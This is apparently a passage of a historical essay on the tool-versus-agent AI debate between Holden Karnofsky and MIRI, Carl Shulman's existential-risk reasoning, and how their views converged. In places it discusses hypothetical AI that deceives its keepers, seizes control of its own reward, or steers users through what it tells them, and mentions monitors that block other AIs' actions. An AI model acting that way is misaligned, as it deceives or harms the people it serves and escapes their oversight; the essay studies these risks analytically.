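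Karnofsky had other doubts, such as whether AGI was near or whether it might negotiate with humans rather than attack them, but he would have found the Institute's case strong if those had been his only objections. His judgement therefore rested on his three main objections, particularly the second, because a dangerous approach is a bad choice only if there is a safer one. He concluded that the Institute's work would most likely have no effect, and that if it had any, it would increase the risk of extinction.

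He also had a low opinion of the organisation. He thought it argued poorly, had few impressive endorsements and avoided tests of its own competence. Its staff and supporters seemed to him to believe they were unusually rational without the achievements to show it, and they spent much of their time on blog posts and rationality training rather than AI. In 2009 the Institute had also lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget of $541,080.

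Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's new executive director, read a draft of the post and said that Karnofsky's complaints were generally either correct, especially about past competence, or mistaken but not yet answered in clear writing. He commented under the post that the Institute was making comprehensive changes. He later explained that two former employees had taken the money, that the Institute had won judgments against both, and that several people now checked the accounts. Karnofsky counted this openness in the Institute's favour.

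Despite his criticisms of the Institute, Karnofsky called the reduction of global catastrophic risks a "relatively high-potential cause" and planned to investigate it further. He advised donors who cared about it to put money in a fund for later grants, partly because withholding money from the Institute would give it a reason to improve. Muehlhauser answered that reforming the Institute was probably easier than starting again, since it already had donors, supporters and experience.

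### Tools, agents and oracles

Google Maps considers possible routes, scores them by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. If you dislike the route, you can change the settings or ignore it. The program does not drive the car, and it has no reason to trick you into taking its advice. Karnofsky called this a tool. He contrasted it with an agent by setting out the instructions each would follow:

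| | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Calculate which action would maximise a chosen quantity, given the existing data | The same calculation |
| Step 2 | Show the user that action, its likely consequences and the alternatives | Carry out the action |

Programmers can write the second step either way if they can separate it from the first. Karnofsky believed that this was possible with almost all existing software, and that AGI should be no different by default. A tool-AGI could also help people design a safe agent, and let them test a utility function before giving it any power.

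The Institute had discussed "oracles", AIs that only answer questions, but Karnofsky thought it was describing agents rather than tools. Its oracle was usually an agent locked in a box, with goals of its own that its keepers had to restrain, or else an agent whose designers had somehow made it want to be helpful. A tool in his sense has no goals, so it may misunderstand a question and rank the wrong option first, but there is no reason to expect it to deceive anyone deliberately.

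Karnofsky had already heard replies to his argument for Tool AI. Some people said that AGI would come from a program rewriting its own code, and that such a program would inevitably become an agent. Karnofsky answered that developers could stop the process after a set number of rounds and end up with a better tool. Others said that a tool would need to gather data, which might require dangerous actions. He answered that a tool could work from fixed data and recommend what to collect next, and that people could relax their supervision gradually as they saw what worked.

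The last reply was that people would build agents anyway, in a race for power. Karnofsky thought that anyone reckless enough to do this would not slow down to apply a theory of Friendliness, so the remedy was security against such people. This is his least convincing answer, because he treats building an agent as a sign of recklessness. A fairly careful company might also give its software more freedom gradually, because customers find this useful and competitors are doing the same.

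### The Institute's reply

In June, Yudkowsky (2012) wrote the Institute's main answer, *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. It credits Muehlhauser and Shulman as contributors, but Yudkowsky takes responsibility for the final text and does not separate their points from his own. He called Karnofsky's tool a "planning Oracle" and argued that building one safely would take nearly the same expertise as building a safe agent, since both need, for example, a model of the world and some way of identifying the user within it. He compared the idea that Friendly AI researchers could work only on agents to the idea that someone who predicts orange sales could not predict banana sales.

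Yudkowsky then went through Karnofsky's short program and found four parts that nobody knew how to build. The program had to understand what the user wanted, predict the consequences of actions, choose among more plans than any computer could check, and explain the result. Karnofsky had hoped it could predict consequences by running a copy of the human method on faster hardware. Yudkowsky replied that people needed decades of mathematics and programming to find out how to solve any Rubik's Cube in at most 20 moves, and that no human brain can do it unaided. He argued that a machine that planned better than humanity would have to do original research and write new programs.

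Explaining the program's plans to people was also a problem. If you ask a chess computer why you should move a pawn, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible moves. Designers could require plans that people understand, but the program might then have to choose between explanations by predicting how people would react to them. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a reader, Viliam Bur, in which a patient asks a program for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program reports that death is certain and near, and the patient commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. Although the program only displays text, it affects the world through the person who reads it.

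This is a serious objection to any system that chooses its words by their effects. It does not apply directly to Karnofsky's design, in which a fixed procedure displays the result, but it is unclear whether any fixed procedure could make a superhuman plan understandable.

Yudkowsky also denied that tools were the obvious default. He argued that many programs act without waiting for human approval, which is often not worth the delay. A computer reallocates memory without asking permission, a car's stability control does not wait for the driver's approval, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. He thought people forget such programs because they mainly notice the ones that show them things. He listed well-known AI researchers and writers who had each thought some other solution obvious, and considered it unfair to blame the Institute for not having discussed tool AI.

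Yudkowsky asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that the chance of catastrophe was 90%. He argued that human values are complicated but not infinitely so, and that a proof was meant to give the AI a chance of working rather than to guarantee safety. Muehlhauser added that a dangerous attempt at Friendliness is still better than no attempt. That is persuasive only if tools are not a safer alternative, so, as Muehlhauser pointed out, Karnofsky's first objection depends on his second.

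### Karnofsky's answer in the comments

Karnofsky tried to make the disagreement more precise by using AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideally intelligent agent. In the comments under Yudkowsky's reply, he proposed a program that would calculate AIXI's best plan, print it in readable form and answer questions about its effects. People would adjust the program until the plan looked safe, and only then carry it out by other means. They would automate more of the process once it had proved reliable.

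Yudkowsky thought that AIXI could not do this even in principle. It predicts only its own sensory inputs, so nobody knew how to give it a goal about the outside world. Its internal models also need not take a form that a person could read. Moreover, asking about a plan's effects does not specify which effects matter. Two plans might both rescue a grandmother from a burning house, but one might destroy her music collection. A program that did not know she valued the music might not mention the difference, and a program that listed every effect would never finish.

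Karnofsky replied that he had wanted clarity about tools and was not defending AIXI. He said that Google Maps also has limited inputs and that nobody could follow a printout of its calculations, but that its map lets people use and check the result. Yudkowsky distrusted the analogy and called this kind of argument "reference class tennis", in which each side picks a different set of past cases and insists that the future will resemble it. He noted that the winning program in a Netflix competition to predict film ratings combined 107 algorithms, and that it would be hard to find out why it made a particular recommendation. Karnofsky suspected that its developers had good ways of finding out, and asked for examples of software that had needed a proof of safety before anyone ran it.

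Another reader offered cryptography and space shuttle navigation, which are good examples of cases where a mistake is too harmful to learn from. But a different reader pointed out that even an encryption scheme with a thoroughly checked proof can fail, because the proof assumes ideal hardware and real processors leak information through their timing and heat. The comparison supports both the Institute's caution and Karnofsky's doubt that a proof would be enough.

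Shulman appears by name in a side dispute. Yudkowsky had written that Hutter came to accept that AIXI would kill its users and seize control of its own reward, but Hutter denied saying so. When a reader asked Shulman for a source, he remembered overhearing part of a conversation at a Singularity Summit between Yudkowsky and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who had resisted the idea and later agreed. Yudkowsky conceded that his memory might be wrong, though he still recalled Hutter proposing a change to AIXI to deal with the problem. Hutter had been Yudkowsky's only example of a designer whom the Institute had convinced, but the dispute does not affect the reasoning about AIXI.

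Muehlhauser's longer reply in July included a broader argument, condensed from an outline he had written with Shulman, Beckstead and Paul Christiano, another researcher. He argued that machines will eventually perform most tasks and will not necessarily do what people like. He thought research could improve the odds and should start early because the problems may take a long time to solve. The argument does not require a sudden leap in AI, or the first AGI to be an agent. Even if the first AGI is a tool, he argued, there will be strong economic reasons to make it autonomous. He illustrated the danger with an example of seven teams, in which the first six carefully build tools and the seventh builds an agent.

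### How the predictions fared

Gwern developed the economic argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool must wait for a person to approve each step, so a business that uses agents can work faster. Agents may also become more intelligent, because they can choose which data to collect and which calculations to spend time on. Gwern added that even an AI that only answers questions could make its task easier by steering users towards simple questions or by making the world more predictable.

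The first widely used large language models nevertheless looked more like tools, producing text on request and then stopping. In 2023 a commenter on *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* judged both camps "fairly wrong", since the models were far more general than the tool camp had expected but also "extremely non-agentic". The commenter thought Karnofsky's narrower claim, that AI need not be an agent, had described the situation well.

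It no longer does. By late 2026 developers routinely ran language models as agents, and the best often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The usual method is close to the master program that Tallinn described in 2011. The model writes the next step, an ordinary program carries it out and returns the result, and the model then writes another step. Karnofsky was right that calculation and execution can be separate pieces of software, but their separation also makes them easy to connect.

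Karnofsky had told Tallinn that people would not connect such a system to anything that acts until they were very confident that it was safe. Companies made such connections while their methods for controlling and monitoring the models were still imperfect. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser were closer to the truth, and for the reason they gave, that waiting for human approval is expensive. Yudkowsky was also right that people would struggle to understand a neural network's reasons, whereas Karnofsky had expected a tool to offer a transparent view of its reasoning.

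Karnofsky was closer to right about how AI development would proceed. Developers built general models by training them, testing them and correcting what went wrong, without first proving them safe. His forecast that specialised programs would overtake the Institute's research before general AI appeared was less accurate, because the same general models came to do many of the jobs he had imagined for separate programs. Neither side's prediction about a system far more intelligent than all of humanity has been tested.

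In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues revived the idea of a powerful AI that does not act, proposing a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and estimate probabilities without having goals of its own. Unlike Karnofsky, who expected software to develop this way naturally, they treated it as something researchers would have to design deliberately. One use they suggested was to check the proposed actions of other AIs and block the dangerous ones, which assumes that somebody will build agents anyway.

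## How the two came to work together at Open Philanthropy, and how far their views met

On 19 August 2013 Karnofsky and Shulman discussed flow-through effects, the indirect and long-run consequences of an action, on a recorded phone call with Beckstead, Christiano and Robert Wiblin of Giving What We Can. A bednet that saves a child, for example, may also affect how many more children the parents have, what the family earns and, eventually, how the country develops. The blogger jefftk transcribed the call in *Flow Through Effects Conversation* (2013).

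### The conversation on flow-through effects

Christiano argued that people know very little about the long-run effects of reducing poverty or speeding up technology, and that GiveWell should put somewhat more effort into finding out. Shulman explained why this would be difficult. Total economic output is a reasonable measure of progress if you care about research, since a larger drug industry funds more of it. But happiness grows more like the logarithm of income, and peace and good government tend to accompany higher income per person. India and Pakistan can afford nuclear weapons because they are large, although many of their people are poor. Shulman thought that a programme which looks spectacular on one measure often does harm on another. The choice of measure affects GiveWell's recommendations, because some health programmes mainly raise earnings while others mainly prevent deaths and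 so change the size of the population.

Karnofsky agreed that these questions were very important but wanted to leave them until last. GiveWell Labs was then making quick studies of many causes, each taking about 20 hours and involving two or three experts. It also planned longer studies involving about 30 experts. He expected to learn a lot from these studies, but he did not believe any estimate of effects a thousand years away would persuade him to drop a promising cause. When another participant asked whether such evidence had ever made an option seem 50% better, he could think of one large case, his switch from US charities to charities in poor countries. Even then, he had needed poverty statistics, visits abroad and many conversations before he trusted the comparison.

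He also argued that nobody can foresee most flow-through effects. He thought humanity had reached the point where settling other planets no longer sounds crazy mainly because people did useful work well, without aiming at the distant future. He therefore would not rule out work on factory farming just because he could not name its long-run benefits. The historical point is fair, but it does little to help a donor choose between causes, since almost any work done well could have unforeseen benefits.

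Wiblin proposed that half a dozen people spend a couple of years on the subject, though he expected them to fail more often than not. Karnofsky said he would love to see someone else try. MIRI's *Effective Altruism and Flow-Through Effects* (2013) records that everyone seemed to agree the research would be valuable but might not get far. Shulman did some of it himself. *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications* lists a post in December 2013 on how to measure flow-through effects, and two in October 2018 on the effects of saving lives and of innovation in different periods of history.

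### Shulman's interview with GiveWell

Shulman left MIRI at the end of August to study computer science, and kept a research post at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The next month, two GiveWell analysts, Alexander Berger and Sean Conley, interviewed him about global catastrophic risks, which could kill a large part of humanity or disrupt industrial civilisation. In GiveWell's *A Conversation with Carl Shulman on September 25, 2013* (2013), he explains that donors can weigh a disaster from which humanity would recover against ordinary charity by counting deaths, economic damage and later effects, whereas the importance of an existential risk depends much more on how one values future generations.

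It also depends on whether the danger will last. The Stern Review, a British government report on climate change, had assumed a one in 1,000 chance of human extinction each year. At that rate civilisation lasts about 1,000 years on average, and its chance of lasting a million years is less than 10⁻⁴³⁴. Shulman still expected a civilisation descended from ours to exist in a million years. For even a 50% chance of that, the annual risk must average less than one in a million. He thought it could fall that far because humanity will eventually run out of dangerous new technologies to discover, violence has declined, settlements in space would be hard to destroy all at once, and better surveillance might stop attackers. This forecast explains why he found the "Charity Doomsday Argument" of 2011 so damaging to a thin-tailed prior.

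Shulman considered AI a larger existential risk than nuclear war. He thought people would probably survive a nuclear winter, which becomes less deadly over time, whereas a hostile AI would become more capable. He also thought many donors who cared about the future were waiting for a recommendation they could trust, and would be interested in one from GiveWell. GiveWell later cited the interview in describing its research into catastrophic risks.

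### The debate with Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky

In January 2014 Karnofsky met Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky to find out where they still disagreed. The transcript appeared as *conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk* (2014). Karnofsky drew a curve of human living standards and power over nature, flat for most of history and then rising steeply. He argued that nobody fully understands why the rise began, so any unprecedented disaster might end it for good. He therefore saw little sense in separating disasters that kill everyone from those that do not. Yudkowsky answered that a disaster with a 90% chance of permanently ruining the future is 90 times as important as one with a 1% chance. Karnofsky accepted the arithmetic but doubted that anyone could estimate the percentages well enough to use it.

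The three agreed about more than they had expected. Karnofsky called existential risks "a great opportunity" and said there was not nearly enough funding. He expected to spend some of the money from Good Ventures, GiveWell's partner foundation, on reducing them. When he repeated his complaint about people who supported MIRI "if there's even a chance" of success, Yudkowsky offered to issue a joint statement.

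Karnofsky did not accept that the value of the future keeps rising in proportion to the number of happy people in it. He compared the world to a painting: he would certainly want someone to clean dirt off it, as he wanted to relieve present suffering, but he was unsure how much better the painting would be if it were much larger. He also gave some weight to the view that donors cannot affect the distant future and should relieve suffering now. He said that one view of the world should not automatically outweigh another just because it implies that far more lives could be saved.

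Yudkowsky objected by describing a reversed lottery ticket, which pays you a dollar but has a one in 100,000 chance of costing someone else a million dollars, an average loss of $10. People who give a possibility little attention because it is unlikely will keep accepting such tickets. Karnofsky replied that he treats reliable and unreliable probabilities differently. That answers the objection for the ticket, whose odds are known, but not for a real danger whose odds nobody can yet measure.

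AI remained a major point of disagreement. Karnofsky thought artificial general intelligence was "overwhelmingly likely to end up being a good thing". He therefore welcomed faster economic growth, which he expected to make people richer, more peaceful and better at handling surprises. Muehlhauser worried that growth would speed up AI development more than safety research, because many people can build AI in parallel while safety research has to proceed step by step.

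### Karnofsky's later essays on uncertainty

In June 2014 Karnofsky published GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*. EA Forum's *Sequence vs. cluster thinking* quotes his definition of sequence thinking, which is to break a decision into questions, make a best guess at each and accept whatever follows. A cluster thinker consults several perspectives, some as crude as "this resembles plans that went badly", and gives less weight to the conclusions that are more uncertain. *Sequence thinking vs cluster thinking* illustrates the difference with a choice between vaccinating children against rotavirus and researching space colonisation. A sequence thinker would multiply the chance of colonisation by the number of future people, while a cluster thinker would give such a very uncertain calculation limited weight, however large the result.

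*Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, published the same month, gives a mathematical version. Suppose several models of an action give expected values e₁, e₂ and so on, and that uᵢ is the standard deviation of what model i would give if someone corrected its mistakes. If these errors are normal and independent, the combined value is

Σ(eᵢ/uᵢ²) / Σ(1/uᵢ²)

The 2011 formula is the special case in which one model is the prior, with e = 0 and u = 1. If one model gives 100 with an uncertainty of 100, and another gives 1 with an uncertainty of 1, the combined value is about 1.01.

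Karnofsky was particularly worried about how people handle tiny probabilities. They feel too unsure to put the chance that a charity's claim is true below one in a million, so they use that figure, multiply it by 10⁵⁰ future lives and become certain that the charity saves 10⁴⁴ lives. He thought their uncertainty should instead make them ignore the calculation and go back to what they believe about charities in general.

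Without naming Shulman, he answered the charge that his view requires a thin-tailed prior contradicted by history. He explained that his prior describes how much good a well-informed person would expect an action to do, rather than how much it turns out to do, much as Beckstead had suggested in 2013. The world can therefore contain spectacular successes, and humanity can have a vast future, without many charities being extraordinary bets. He added that the prior can have fat tails, because an estimate uncertain enough to contain almost no information will hardly change any prior.

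This answers much of Shulman's complaint. A prior about charities no longer implies that humanity is doomed to an early end, and the essay allows for projects such as the asteroid search, whose benefits could be calculated fairly well in advance. But in a note added in July, Karnofsky conceded that the essay uses medians rather than averages, because very fat tails make the averages unrealistically high. Expected value is an average, and under the power law with an exponent of 0.5, the median charity is worth only 4 while the average is infinite. Karnofsky believed his conclusions would hold for averages too, but said he had not done the work needed to build a realistic example.

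### Karnofsky's change of mind about AI

In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) announced that he had gone from sceptic to advocate of work on AI risk. Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* gives the full account. He says he had long wondered why so few experts shared MIRI's worries. He had assumed they had strong objections they weren't bothering to explain, and his best guess in 2012 was that the objections concerned tools and agents.

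After Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on AI. He gathered from them that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the problem or afraid of looking unserious, and did not necessarily have reasons for dismissing it. In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of machines more capable than humans. It attracted a good deal of praise, though Karnofsky had expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it because its message was close to MIRI's. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, agreed that there was a problem in giving machines the right goals. Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak, and none of the AI researchers among the critics used his argument about tools. Reports from a conference in Puerto Rico in early 2015 convinced him that the strong objections he had imagined did not exist.

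Technical progress mattered too, though he ranked it lower. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, and he saw that this might make agents easier to build than tools. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks, made it hard to see how a program reaches its answers. He had previously thought both problems possible but unlikely.

His general outlook had also changed. In 2007 he distrusted any plan that did not let people try something, see the result and adjust. He later read about the history of philanthropy and science and found that more successes than he expected had come mainly from reasoning. He was also struck by how many of Jeremy Bentham's unpopular moral views now look right. These examples are suggestive, but he collected them informally, and people are more likely to remember thinkers who turned out to be right. He still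 thought it unwise to act on an idea just because it is logical and has no obvious flaw. He also rejected the claim that people who care about future generations cannot rationally give to GiveWell's top charities.

### The AI programme and Shulman's role

By then GiveWell Labs had become the Open Philanthropy Project. In 2015 it hired Daniel Dewey to survey the field and helped fund a round of research grants by the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the Puerto Rico conference. That year Karnofsky also came to expect transformative AI sooner, and in 2016 he called the cause an outstanding opportunity for philanthropy.

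Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 while stating strong reservations about the technical research it had reviewed. In 2017 it gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, after an outside machine learning researcher had praised its work on logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Karnofsky's organisation thus funded the charity he had declined to recommend, though it still had doubts about MIRI's research after he had stopped doubting its cause. In 2017 Open Philanthropy also gave OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board.

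In August 2016 Muehlhauser, who had moved from MIRI to Open Philanthropy, interviewed Shulman about how to decide which beings deserve moral concern. Open Philanthropy's *Carl Shulman, Research Associate, Future of Humanity Institute* (2016) lists only his Oxford post. The clearest evidence of a formal role is a $5 million grant, which EA Forum's *Carl Shulman* dates to March 2018. Open Philanthropy gave the money to the Centre for Effective Altruism for a fund that Shulman would run, and described him as one of its own advisers. Karnofsky was the staff member responsible for the grant. Open Philanthropy had come to believe, from experience of Shulman's advice, that he might find excellent grants it could not, and that he could spend a first $5 million better than it could spend its own last $5 million. It is not clear when he became an adviser.

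### Shulman's cost-benefit case

In the interview *Carl Shulman on the common-sense case for existential risk work* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), Shulman argued that governments should do much more to prevent such disasters even if they place no special value on the distant future. 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation that produced the interview, calculates that if the US government will pay about $4 million to save one citizen, the deaths of all 330 million would be a loss of about $1,300 trillion. If the chance of such a catastrophe this century is one in six, a 1% relative reduction in that chance is worth about $2.2 trillion, counting only Americans alive today.

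The asteroid search is a harder test because the danger is so small. 80,000 Hours quotes Shulman as saying that losing civilisation would probably be worse than losing one year of the world's economic output. With output of about $100 trillion a year, even that low valuation justifies spending $100 million a century, roughly what the search cost, to remove a one-in-a-million risk.

A government's standard is much easier to meet than GiveWell's. On Kaas's figures, the search saves one person now alive for every $10,000. That is far less than the $4 million a government will pay to save a life, but more than the roughly $5,000 that GiveWell has recently estimated for its best charities. On the one-in-six estimate, reducing the danger by a hundredth would save about 13 million people now alive, so it would match those charities if it cost no more than about $65 billion. A donor cannot tell from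 this calculation whether a particular AI project reduces the danger at all.

Even so, this is close to the kind of argument Karnofsky had wanted in 2011. Readers can check parts of it against experience, and it does not rely on a vast number of future lives to make up for a tiny chance of success. Shulman pointed to the asteroid programme as a success and to the Soviet Union's biological weapons as evidence that governments do build such weapons. The evidence on AI is thinner, because estimates of both the size of the danger and the value of any remedy depend heavily on judgement. Shulman also explained in the interview why he was not excited by "strong longtermism", the view that effects on the distant future matter most in our most important choices.

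### Where the two men went next

In February 2021, the EA Forum's biography of Shulman still described him as an adviser to Open Philanthropy. The Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024. In another interview with 80,000 Hours that year, Shulman explained why he did not support enforced pauses on AI research.

Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in April 2024 and, according to Alignment Forum, went to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace to work on the security risks of AI. Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving. It has directed more than $5 billion in grants since 2014, and one of its funds supports work on advanced AI.

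Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025. That July he told Wiblin that he was not a neutral party, because he is married to the company's president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei. Her brother, Dario Amodei, had worked out the 2011 formula. Karnofsky said the marriage was one reason to work at Anthropic, since nobody would see him as independent anywhere else.

Karnofsky rated humanity's handling of AI close to 0 out of 10. He gave roughly even odds that things would go well if people remained reckless, though in 2014 he had thought a good outcome overwhelmingly likely. He wanted AI development to slow down, but did not think Anthropic should drop out of the race, because too many of its competitors do not believe in the danger and would be glad to see it go. He preferred to find safety measures so cheap that other companies would adopt them. He modeled this approach on a campaign, funded by Open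 Philanthropy, that had persuaded food companies to promise to stop buying eggs from caged hens. He accepted that only government policy could make the risk really low. The egg campaign is a reason for optimism about cheap measures, but less so about measures that would make a company fall behind.

### Why their views converged

Shulman had some influence on Karnofsky. He helped introduce him to existential risk in 2007, and in 2016 Karnofsky singled out his reasoning for praise, saying that Shulman was broadly knowledgeable and read his sources as critically as GiveWell did. But Karnofsky gave this as a reason for thinking better of effective altruists, a loose community trying to do as much good as possible, and not as a reason for changing his mind about AI. He also mentioned sharing a house with Beckstead, who knew many effective altruists well, but thought his changing social circle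 had played only a minor part in that change of mind. People can misjudge what influenced them, so Shulman may have mattered more than this account suggests, but there is little evidence that their 2011 argument was decisive.

The reaction to *Superintelligence* seems to have done the most to change Karnofsky's mind about AI, since he called it the most dramatic step and could say what reaction he had expected instead. Advances in machine learning also helped by weakening his argument for tool AI.

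The two had agreed more about charity in general than their dispute suggested. In 2012, while still rejecting MIRI, Karnofsky had called catastrophic risks a promising cause. In November 2013, Beckstead and Shulman wrote in *A Long-run perspective on strategic cause selection and philanthropy* that with unlimited money they would systematically examine a wide variety of causes, as GiveWell Labs was already doing. This agreement helps explain why they could work together, but it does not explain Karnofsky's change of view on AI, which he described as fairly dramatic.

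Some differences remain on record. Shulman had raised the difficulty of calculating an average from a distribution with fat tails, and Karnofsky has allowed for fat tails without showing how to do it. Shulman also kept trying to measure long-run effects that Karnofsky had expected to remain mostly guesswork. In 2016 Karnofsky wrote that even the effective altruists who had impressed him most gave too little weight to learning from results. Shulman was the only one of them he named.
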